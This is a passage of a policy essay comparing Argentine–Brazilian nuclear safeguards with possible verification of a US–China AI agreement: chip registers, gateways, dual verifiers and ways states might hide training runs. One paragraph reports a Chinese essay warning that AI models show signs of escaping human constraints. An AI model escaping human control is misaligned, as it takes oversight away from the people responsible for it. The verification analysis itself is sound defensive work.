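The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the main exporting countries coordinate their controls, tightened its rules in 2011. Its members wanted to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to countries with an Additional Protocol. But Argentina and Brazil both belonged to the group, and it decides by consensus, so either could have blocked a rule that excluded it.

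The resulting guideline allows such sales if the buyer has a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. "Pending this", a buyer can also qualify by applying appropriate safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including "a regional accounting and control arrangement for nuclear materials" approved by the IAEA's Board. The Board had approved the Quadripartite Agreement on 7 December 1991, so the clause fits Argentina and Brazil without naming them. Euratom's members didn't need it because they already had protocols.

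The guideline accepts the arrangement as sufficient for a sale, but "pending this" implies that an Additional Protocol should follow. The group therefore did not recognise the arrangement as equivalent to a protocol, as supporters of ABACC often say it did. The guideline also sets no deadline for a protocol, so the two countries can rely on the exception indefinitely.

The exception reflects the terms exporters could agree on and doesn't affect what inspectors can see. A buyer must also meet the group's other conditions, and no supplier has to sell. The wider pressure also remains. Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly review of countries' nuclear policies still includes making the protocol a condition of supply among its topics on export controls (Hiroshima Prefecture, 2026).

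### What a neighbour might know

Argentina can learn about Brazil without relying on inspection rights. Its nuclear engineers meet their Brazilian colleagues at conferences and on joint projects. They may notice that a specialist has stopped publishing, or that a supplier of high-strength steel has a large new customer it won't discuss. Argentina also has diplomats in Brasília and an intelligence service. Brazil can learn about Argentina in the same ways.

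Such knowledge might reveal a hidden plant sooner than a routine inspection would, but in the 1980s the two countries were better at judging each other's intentions than at finding particular sites. Argentina knew that Brazil was working on enrichment, but a newspaper, not Argentina, revealed the test shafts at Cachimbo. Argentina's own success at enrichment surprised Brazilian officials.

They also had grounds for suspicion then that they lack now, because both governments were running programmes outside international inspection and each knew it. After more than thirty years of clean reports, Argentine intelligence may have few people watching Brazilian centrifuges. Trust makes cooperation easier, but it may also weaken the independent monitoring that would make a neighbour useful as a verifier.

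If Argentina learned of a suspicious site, it could ask Brazil about it privately, ask ABACC to use its own power to conduct a special inspection, or pass the information to the IAEA. A private question would carry the least risk but would warn Brazil. Going to ABACC would bring Brazilian officials into the discussion at once. The IAEA could compare the tip with satellite images and trade data without revealing its source, but Argentina's partnership with Brazil could suffer if Brazil guessed where it came from. There is no public sign that either government has ever given the IAEA such a tip about the other.

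The IAEA would still need to check a neighbour's tip, because the neighbour might be mistaken or want to embarrass a rival. If Brazil had an Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA could ask to visit a suspect workshop without publicly accusing Brazil of anything. Otherwise, it would probably have to request a special inspection based on information it couldn't disclose. Argentina's knowledge of Brazil would therefore be more useful with a protocol in force, which weakens the claim that mutual checks make one unnecessary.

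## Which parts of the arrangement could be used to verify an AI agreement?

The United States and China have no AI agreement to verify. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), they agreed in September 2026 to start talks on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Researchers have drafted a treaty that provides for inspectors.

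### A draft treaty for two rivals

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out, article by article, a treaty that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears superintelligence could wipe out humanity.

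The treaty would work mainly by limiting training, in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Training would be measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOPs. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and larger ones would be banned. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the leading edge in 2025. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 that year, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit.

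Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. A common technical body does the daily work. The Council appoints and can dismiss the body's director, its members pay for the body, and either country can veto its decisions.

Before a run in the middle band, the operator would have to show the technical body its training code and data. Under Article IV, inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Under Article X, each country would also conduct its own verification effort, building on its intelligence agencies. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues expect these separate efforts to provide redundancy.

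The draft's arrangement only partly matches the South American one. Its common technical body resembles ABACC more than the IAEA, because the two main countries under inspection control it equally. Its national efforts resemble the inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union made of each other's missiles, which the draft cites as a precedent. The draft has no counterpart to the IAEA, which Argentina and Brazil don't control.

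That gap is clearest in the rules on suspected secret sites. A country with credible evidence can request a "challenge inspection", and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but neither Argentina nor Brazil has a veto there.

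Article XII of the draft offers a cruder remedy by letting a country act alone on credible evidence, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on data centres. If the United States found a hidden Chinese project, it wouldn't need China's consent to respond. Other governments would have to decide whether to believe the accusation without an outside inspectorate to consult.

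The two national teams would work for different employers and have strong motives to catch violations by the other country. But they would rely on much of the same evidence, because both would start from the same registers, monitoring data and inspection reports. A blind spot in the technical body's cameras would affect both countries, even if they received unfiltered footage. Their satellites and spies would be separate, and those are most useful for finding large hidden sites.

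### What others have proposed

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "largely independent" layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips: network taps, which intercept data passing between chips, and sensors, which measure such things as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

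Baker and colleagues' six layers are independent methods, but a single inspectorate could run them all, and a government that controlled it could suppress the findings from all six. Baker and colleagues leave open which organisations should do the checking, a question that ABACC and the IAEA had to settle. They also warn that cheats could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It concludes that inspectors could verify rules on data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort to install purpose-built hardware.

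Some of that hardware now exists as prototypes. In July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support such tools, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds these tools, so it has an interest in the field's success. It is working on a pilot that reruns a sample of a computer's declared work to check whether the results match. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including the failures.

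Earlier work laid out most of the options. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concluded that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) listed ten methods, from satellite images to automatic reports from the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argued that on-site inspectors could often make up for technology that wasn't ready.

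ABACC is almost absent from these discussions. The first thirteen articles of the draft treaty and the commentary on them cite the IAEA, the Chemical Weapons Convention and several American–Soviet treaties, but not ABACC. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) discusses the IAEA's tools without mentioning ABACC. Baker lists the Quadripartite Agreement among his references but leaves ABACC out of his summary of lessons. The newest proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), comes from Chinese and Western researchers and draws on past cooperation more generally. These researchers therefore did not make the comparisons with ABACC below, and might not accept them.

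### From uranium to chips

| In Argentina and Brazil | Possible counterpart | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | AI chips | Well for counting, badly for knowing their use |
| Material balance | Chip register | Well, and with less measurement error |
| Enrichment plants | Large data centres | Partly: both can switch to forbidden work, but data centres switch faster |
| Seals and cameras | Chip security features, network taps, power meters | Partly: much of the technology is unproven |
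| Crossed inspectors | Chinese inspectors in American data centres, and the reverse | Well, but with more at stake if secrets leak |
| The IAEA beside ABACC | None in the draft treaty | A gap |

Chips are the natural thing to count. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that advanced AI needs computing power, and that the large sites that supply it are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. It also helps that few companies make the equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) found that each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

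A chip is also easier to account for than uranium powder, because it is a solid object that can carry a serial number, like a fuel assembly, while some of the powder sticks to the pipes. As a machine, though, it is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. Inspectors who know where every chip is can work out how much computing a country could do, but not what it is computing, just as they can't tell from a count of centrifuges how far the gas inside has been enriched.

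**The register.** Article V of the draft treaty would give countries 120 days to list every large cluster, with the location, type, number and connections of its chips, and serial numbers where available. They would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The balance is simple:

chips that should be there = chips at the start + deliveries − transfers out − certified destructions

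Even a small gap in the chip count needs explaining, unlike with uranium powder. The draft also counts broken chips as working ones until inspectors have overseen their destruction, so nobody can write off good chips as scrap. Krawec proposes a similar "hardware inventory report" but rates its feasibility as low for now, because no organisation has the power to demand one.

As with the empty drums, an operator could remove a chip and leave a dummy with the same serial number, so inspectors would have to test a sample of chips. Unlike inspectors in Brazil, which mines its own uranium, they could also check declarations against an outside supplier's records. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, so its records could show how many chips existed before either government declared any. That check will weaken as China builds up its own chip industry.

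Like an enrichment plant, a large data centre can do permitted and forbidden work with the same equipment. It can run a finished model for customers, which is called inference, or train a new one. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference, so Scher and colleagues suggest that slow cables could prevent training while still allowing inference.

Inspectors might also monitor what enters and leaves a data centre, as they did at the Resende enrichment plant. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The gateway computes hashes of the traffic, which are short digital fingerprints that do not reveal its content, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator stores the traffic itself. The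 verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data in a secure facility, where software checks it against the declared work.

The gateway would make it hard to smuggle out the results of secret training, but it wouldn't directly stop the training or help with undeclared data centres. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Wasil and colleagues list several ways to hide a data centre, including building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water and putting it inside a power plant. A second inspectorate that visited only declared sites would do little to find hidden ones.

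**Seals and cameras.** The closest equivalent to a seal would be a security feature inside the chip that could prove what software the chip had run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that these features need more research before regulators can rely on them. Attackers can learn a chip's secrets by measuring its power use or timing. If someone breaks the cryptography built into the hardware, the owner may have to replace the hardware.

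Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips. If both verifiers relied on its security features, China would have to trust an American device to check American compliance. ABACC and the IAEA have a milder version of this problem when they audit plants with software that ABACC wrote. Examining the chips wouldn't fully solve the problem for AI, because hidden changes can be extremely hard to find. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid it by designing a gateway in which the two sides don't have to trust the same processor.

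ABACC's rule that inspectors visit only the other country would carry over directly to an AI agreement. The draft treaty is looser, since it calls for American and Chinese inspectors together at every large training run. At an American site, the Chinese inspector would be the real check on the United States, and the American inspector would mostly be a witness. In other countries, both inspectors would be outsiders.

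ABACC's part-time staffing would transfer less well, because the draft treaty calls for continuous on-site verification. The direct equivalent of an ABACC inspector would be an engineer from a Chinese AI company working inside an American rival's data centre. That engineer would know what to look for, but would also recognise technology worth stealing. Governments would probably prefer officials or academics, who might have more trouble keeping up with the technology.

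### Where the comparison breaks

When someone steals uranium, the stock shrinks and a good measurement shows the loss. Material accounting can't detect the theft of an AI model this way, because copying the model leaves the original intact. AI also has no counterpart to the equations for checking an enrichment plant from outside, and a model that took months to train can be carried out of a building on a few storage drives.

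Inspectors also cannot start with a complete inventory of models, as they did with uranium in the 1990s. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall the published weights, and their treaty would only limit further training of those models.

Computing runs can also be too short for surprise visits to catch reliably. Five surprise visits a year had a 73 percent chance of catching a twelve-week secret run at the hypothetical enrichment plant. Ten thousand H100s at half their rated speed can do 10^24 operations in about 56 hours, and the chance that at least one of five visits would fall within that time is about 3 percent. A site with 100,000 chips would finish in under six hours. Unannounced visits could still help if the machines continuously kept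 accurate logs.

Inspectors could instead add up the computing that a site has declared and compare the total with an estimate based on the site's power use. This is similar to a material balance and, like one, is less sensitive at large facilities. In a month, 100,000 H100s at half speed do about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. A forbidden run of 10^24 operations is less than 1 percent of that. If the power meters and the conversion from power to computing are uncertain by 1 percent, inspectors could not distinguish the run from measurement error. At a site a tenth of the size, the same run would be nearly 8 percent of the month's work and easy to detect.

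All these calculations use the draft treaty's limit of 10^24, which no government has adopted. AI has no agreed unit like the significant quantity, and Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They would require countries to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s, whereas Baker and colleagues focus on uses of thousands of high-end chips for several months. An inspectorate would need very different staff and powers for each approach.

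Any number governments did agree on would go out of date, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. Sixteen H100s would take two years to do 10^24 operations. After two years of progress at that rate, they could train an equally capable model in about twelve weeks. That is one reason the draft treaty also bans research into better training methods. The physics of a bomb doesn't change, so inspectors don't have to keep lowering the significant quantity.

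### Two verifiers and 80,000 chips

Suppose a country has declared 80,000 H100s in five data centres, each with 2,000 servers of eight chips. The operator has removed all the chips from 100 of these servers for a secret project and replaced them with dummies that carry copied serial numbers. The 800 missing chips make a cluster fifty times as large as the draft treaty would allow outside declared sites.

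A verifier that accepts a 5 percent chance of picking no affected server has to test 295 of the 10,000, by the formula inspectors use for drums. It should spread the tests over all five sites, 59 to each. If it tested servers at only one site, chosen at random, and the operator had put all the dummies at another, it would find none of them.

A verifier can also fail in other ways. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that someone has deleted the affected servers from the register before the verifier receives it, and a 3 percent chance that someone has stolen the cryptographic key that the testing devices use to sign their readings, and can forge those readings. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance that the testing software accepts dummies as real chips, and a 5 percent chance that the verifier's staff explain away a correct warning. All these figures are made up. Together with the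 sampling risk, they give each verifier an 18.5 percent chance of missing the theft.

Each row of the table separates one more part of the two verifiers' work:

| What the two verifiers keep separate | Chance that both miss the theft |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.5% |
| Samples | 14.4% |
| Also the route for declarations | 12.9% |
| Also the keys | 10.6% |
| Also the tools | 6.9% |
| Also the findings, until both have recorded them | 3.4% |

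With real figures, the biggest gain would come from separating whatever was most likely to fail.

Unlike ABACC and the IAEA, each verifier would draw its own sample of 295 servers, and together they would test about 580 different ones. They should still test a few of the same servers to compare their tools. Separate samples would also help in checking the gateway's records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if an operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing it. If two verifiers each made 3,200 checks independently, the chance would rise to 99.8 percent, but if they both checked the same records, it would stay at 96 percent.

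Inspecting sites separately would also help. While both verifiers are at one data centre, the operator could move real chips between the other four to fill gaps before the next inspection. If the verifiers visited two sites on the same day without warning, the operator would have fewer chips to borrow. Serial numbers that the operator couldn't copy would also expose chips that had been moved.

**Declarations.** In the draft treaty, the American and Chinese efforts would receive declarations through the technical body, as the IAEA does through ABACC. An operator could just as easily send a signed copy of the register to each verifier at the same time. If someone then altered one copy, the two would no longer match. To catch an operator who signs a false list, the verifiers would also need records from someone else, such as the chipmaker's list of deliveries.

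Two AI verifiers could each fit their own power meter and sign its readings with their own key, instead of sharing a digital certificate as ABACC and the IAEA do in their cameras. A thief would then have to steal both keys to forge both sets of readings. The verifiers might not need two gateways, however. Cankaya and colleagues use a passive splitter, a piece of glass fibre that divides a beam of light, to give the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. Another splitter could feed a second verifier, although Cankaya and colleagues don't propose this.

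Each verifier should have its own key for monitoring chips, but switching chips off should require both verifiers' keys. Article VII of the draft treaty allows remote shutdown if inspectors can't verify compliance. If either verifier could do that alone, someone who stole one key might be able to disable a country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

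The verifiers could agree on the rules for a test and have separate teams write the software. Making the two programs independent is harder than it sounds, because both teams might copy the same flawed piece of open-source code, and both programs might depend on the same feature of Nvidia's chips. The best way to check would be to have a team like the one at Lucid's site plant the same 20 dummies for both and see whether both programs miss the same ones.

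Each verifier would write down its findings and give the other a hash of the document before reading the other's report. Any later change to the document would produce a different hash. The South American Protocol has no such rule. Recording findings first would add almost no burden, except perhaps a few hours' delay. The verifiers would need an exception for emergencies, such as a warning about a forbidden run that will finish that night.

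### What the separation costs

Two verifiers would raise more false alarms than one. If each made 20 site inspections a year and wrongly reported a problem in 5 percent of them, one verifier would raise one false alarm a year on average, and two would raise two. Each alarm could become a diplomatic incident between governments that distrust each other.

The verifiers could avoid nearly all of these false alarms by reporting only what both had found. They would then raise a false alarm about once in twenty years, but they would catch the theft in the example only 66 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent if either could raise the alarm alone. Under a better rule, a warning from either verifier would trigger an immediate joint check of the servers, and the verifiers would make an accusation only if the check confirmed the warning. The operator would have to leave those servers untouched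 until the check was finished.

Exposure of secrets is the more serious drawback. Every additional inspector, meter and program could be used to spy, so the operator has to examine each of them. The damage could also be greater than at Resende. Someone who copied a model's weights could run the model the same day on suitable chips, whereas an engineer who memorised the shape of a Brazilian centrifuge would still have needed years to build one.

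The draft treaty forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training site. Article VII also allows less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities, in exchange for more automatic monitoring. Reduced access is reasonable for a military data centre that does no AI work, but a government could abuse the provision by calling its most important AI site sensitive. The gateway offers better protection because the verifier sees only hashes and the operator can check that nothing else gets out. But the content still has to go to the secure facility for checking, so if two verifiers each insisted on their own facility, the operator would have to trust both.

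Testing 580 servers instead of 295 would also cause more disruption, because more machines would be out of service, though still under 6 percent of the total. Baker made a rough estimate that inspecting chips in large data centres would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections. His estimate covered one inspection system, and a second set of staff would add a good deal to the cost.

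The five kinds of separation differ widely in how intrusive they would be. Sending the register to both verifiers and recording findings before comparing them would expose almost no extra secrets, so negotiators could include both from the start. Separate samples would mean more interruptions. Separate tools and keys would put more foreign equipment inside the data centre, which companies would probably resist most. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. An AI agreement could likewise begin with one jointly examined set of devices and add a second once both governments had seen that the first didn't leak information.

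## Do the United States and China have the conditions that made the arrangement possible?

When Argentina and Brazil signed their 1991 treaties, they had been in contact about nuclear matters for more than a decade, and neither had built a bomb. The United States and China held their first official AI talks in 2024, let them lapse and agreed to resume them in 2026. Both already use the technology that an agreement would limit. But the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile bases while each had thousands of nuclear warheads, so some of the South American conditions can't have been necessary.

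### Why nobody has copied ABACC

ABACC remains the world's only bilateral safeguards agency, according to Physics Today's *ABACC to the future*. Some have suggested copying it. DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, thought regional arrangements could help build confidence in South Asia, the Middle East and perhaps Korea.

Korea came closest. In a joint declaration at the end of 1991, North and South Korea renounced nuclear weapons and promised to inspect each other. Each side would choose what to inspect in the other, but both had to agree on the choice. A joint commission began work in March 1992 and made some progress on how to inspect nuclear plants. Then the North asked to inspect American military bases in the South, and the South asked to inspect important military sites in the North. The dispute worsened when the IAEA requested a special inspection and the United States and South Korea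 resumed a large military exercise. The talks stopped in early 1993.

Cheon, a South Korean researcher, argues in *Applying ABACC Experiences to the Korean Peninsula* that it was a mistake to start with inspections before building any confidence. Cheon proposed starting with small confidence-building measures, followed by mutual inspections, a joint agency and finally an agreement with the IAEA. The joint agency would have gone further than ABACC by taking control of all the nuclear material either side imported, exported or produced, and distributing it to the plants. It would have known exactly what each plant had received, but it would also have been inspecting material it had delivered itself.

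When Cheon presented the plan, about ten years after ABACC's founding, one listener objected that a better procedure wouldn't help if North Korea didn't want inspections. The listener also pointed out that neither Argentina nor Brazil had feared that the other would destroy it. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, which supports the objection.

In the Middle East, Israel showed the most interest. Another participant in the discussion, who had helped run workshops there on ABACC, described intense curiosity at Israel's defence ministry and atomic energy commission. The Israelis would not believe an IAEA finding that Iran had no nuclear weapons unless their own people had taken part in the inspections. But mutual inspections would have brought their neighbours' inspectors into Israel, which has never acknowledged the nuclear weapons that most experts believe it has. A regional zone free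 of such weapons is still only being studied, for example in the review of past verification cases by Carlson (2021), in *Nuclear Verification in a Middle East WMD Free Zone*.

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and full inspections would expose how much bomb material each has. They have agreed to a much smaller arrangement, in which each promises not to attack the other's nuclear sites. They have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992, but neither sends inspectors to check the other's list.

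In all three regions, at least one government had or wanted nuclear weapons, and at least one feared for its survival. Argentina and Brazil were "rivals rather than mortal enemies", in a phrase quoted by Physics Today.

### How two enemies inspected each other

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspectors from each country counted the other's missiles at the start, watched them being destroyed and could make up to 185 short-notice visits over thirteen years. The United States also kept inspectors at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and the Soviet Union kept inspectors at the gates of one in Magna, Utah.

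Each government relied on its own inspectors and satellites, with no third verifier, and could build new missiles if it caught the other cheating. They also settled disputes directly. In March 1990, for example, missiles left Votkinsk without the X-ray inspection that the Americans said the treaty allowed, and the two governments had to negotiate how to use the equipment.

The treaty was easier to accept because both countries kept their long-range missiles, and even the warheads from the missiles they destroyed. A hidden stock of banned missiles would have been a serious violation, but it wouldn't have left the other side defenceless.

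The United States was also less open to inspection than it had first seemed. It had demanded the right to inspect suspicious sites anywhere, but dropped the demand in 1987 as the Soviet Union became more willing to accept intrusive inspections. Officials had realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American defence plants. American AI companies would probably raise a similar objection to Chinese inspectors.

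The three cases below differ in many ways at once, so they can rule out some conditions as necessary but can't prove that any one of them made the difference:

| Condition | Argentina and Brazil, 1991 | United States and Soviet Union, 1987 | The two Koreas, 1992 | United States and China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior contact | Eleven years, with visits to secret plants | Nearly two decades of arms talks | About two years of high-level talks | Brief and interrupted |
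| No weapons built | Yes | No | Unclear for the North | No close equivalent, as both already use advanced AI |
| Similar programmes | Roughly | Roughly | No | Close in models, far apart in chips |
| Shared wish to keep outsiders away | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Outside pressure | Strong | Some, mainly from allies | Strong | Weak |
| Third verifier | IAEA | None | IAEA | None |
| Outcome | Inspections continue | Thirteen years of inspections | No mutual inspections | Talks only |

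### Contact between Washington and Beijing

Of these conditions, years of contact seem closest to being necessary, because both successful pairs had them. In South America, the contact included scientists, whom VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification* credits with designing the mutual inspections that officials then wrote into agreements. Negotiators who have already visited each other's plants know what inspectors will need to see and what the owner will want to hide.

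American and Chinese officials have had much less contact of this kind. They first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

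Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks again. In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments set up a regular dialogue, agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, and planned the next round of talks for November (Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks aren't limited to machines smarter than people. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the American text alongside the Chinese one, which just says "AI".

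On 19 November the presidents met in Shenzhen, for the third time that year. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but Bessent did not describe any way to check it. By early December, neither government had publicly reported that the November round of the dialogue had taken place. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

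Three meetings in a year are more than Argentina's and Brazil's presidents usually held in the 1980s. But no equivalent of Sarney's tour of the Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant is publicly known. American and Chinese researchers also have fewer chances to meet than before, according to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommends meetings in third countries, where experts needn't fear that taking part will cause them trouble later.

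The two governments were also quarrelling throughout these months. In September, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive resigned shortly before the Shenzhen meeting over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Proposing Chinese inspectors for American data centres would be hard in that atmosphere.

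Xiao had advised both governments in early September to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced tighter limits on advanced chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The licence requirement took effect on the day of the meeting, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The presidents met anyway, so a quarrel over chips doesn't automatically stop the talks, but it may make officials less willing to discuss sensitive technical details.

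### Weapons, parity and pressure

Argentina and Brazil could reach an agreement more easily because neither had nuclear weapons to give up or hide. The missile treaty shows that countries with nuclear weapons can also agree to inspect each other. But having no weapons may matter more for an agreement as broad as the South American one, which covers all nuclear material. No two countries with nuclear weapons have accepted inspections that broad from each other.

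For AI, this favours a narrow agreement that leaves both countries with most of what they have. A limit on the largest new training runs would let them keep their existing models, much as the missile treaty let them keep their other weapons. But a few hundred hidden missiles added little to the Soviet Union's total arsenal, whereas a single secret training run might produce a model far better than anything the other country had. The more a government believes one such model could be decisive, the more inspection it will want before accepting a limit.

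Similar programmes help because both sides then give up about the same amount when they accept a limit. Brazil became more willing to negotiate with Argentina once it could enrich uranium too. American and Chinese models are fairly close in capability, and Xiao describes the shock in Silicon Valley when the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3. The gap in chips is wider, and Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind". He also argued that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

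China might refuse an agreement that froze the number of chips, because it would preserve the American lead, and the United States might refuse one that let China catch up. Parity can't be strictly necessary, though, because the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted that treaty for other reasons, including relief from the cost of the arms race.

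Argentina and Brazil created their own inspectorate because both wanted to keep outsiders away, but the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other without one. Washington and Beijing share some of this wish, since neither would want other countries deciding how it may use AI. But each worries more about the other than about any outsider. They also support rival groups. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in 2026, and some in Washington saw it as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the supply of chips and other AI technology.

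The IAEA came into South America mainly because of outside pressure. Exporters wouldn't sell nuclear technology without its safeguards. Nobody can put the same pressure on the United States over AI, since it controls much of the chip supply. The United States can press China, but only as a party to the agreement. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only countries with approved AI rules could import the best chips. This might attract countries that make no advanced chips, but China might see it as another American export control, particularly if American companies could keep buying chips whatever their own government did.

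Export limits can also lead a country to develop the restricted technology itself, as when American pressure in the 1970s encouraged Argentina to build its own enrichment plant. China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips the United States still allows it to buy, according to AsiaOne, as it tries to develop its own. The longer that continues, the less China would gain from a promise of American chips in exchange for inspections.

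Fear of AI might replace outside pressure. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that leading AI models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay suggests that officials in Beijing can now openly argue for limits, though it is not an offer to negotiate.

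Trump was more relaxed in Shenzhen the same month. He called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed very careful management. Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspections although neither greatly feared the other's nuclear programme, so the United States and China don't have to be equally alarmed about AI to reach an agreement. Each government does have to see a benefit, and the United States, which is ahead, has less reason than China to welcome a limit that would slow the leader.

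### Who could play the IAEA's part?

The IAEA had decades of inspection experience when Argentina and Brazil invited it in, and AI has no comparable inspectorate. Belfield suggested in 2024 that an International AI Agency could grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. The agency would start with those tests and later try out inspections of data centres, a process he expected to take years or decades. The network then included the United States, the European Union and other countries friendly to the United States, but not China. China would see an inspectorate that grew out of this network as a group of partners checking one another, much as the rest of the world would see ABACC if the IAEA didn't exist.

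WAICO would have the opposite problem, because the United States would see it as China's organisation. The United Nations includes both countries, but Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed any attempt to control or stifle AI. Reports of his exact words differ. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), in Turkish, says "globalist regulation". If he said "robust", he was objecting to strict rules of any kind, but if he said "globalist", he might still accept an agreement with China alone. Either way, he is unlikely to support a new world agency.

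Both countries already accept outside inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, who visit declared chemical plants in each. The convention also allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites, but no country has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. American law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. This suggests that both governments could accept routine visits to declared data centres but would be reluctant to let outsiders search for secret ones.

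The verifier most acceptable to both governments might be a small technical body staffed by people from countries they both tolerate. It would check facts but have no power to make rules, which could make it easier for Washington to accept. China might accept it if neither the inspectors nor the money came mainly from American allies. Both governments could object to individual inspectors, as Argentina and Brazil can with the IAEA's. But they would have to give up the power to stop the body from reporting its findings, or it would be no more independent of them than ABACC is of Argentina and Brazil.

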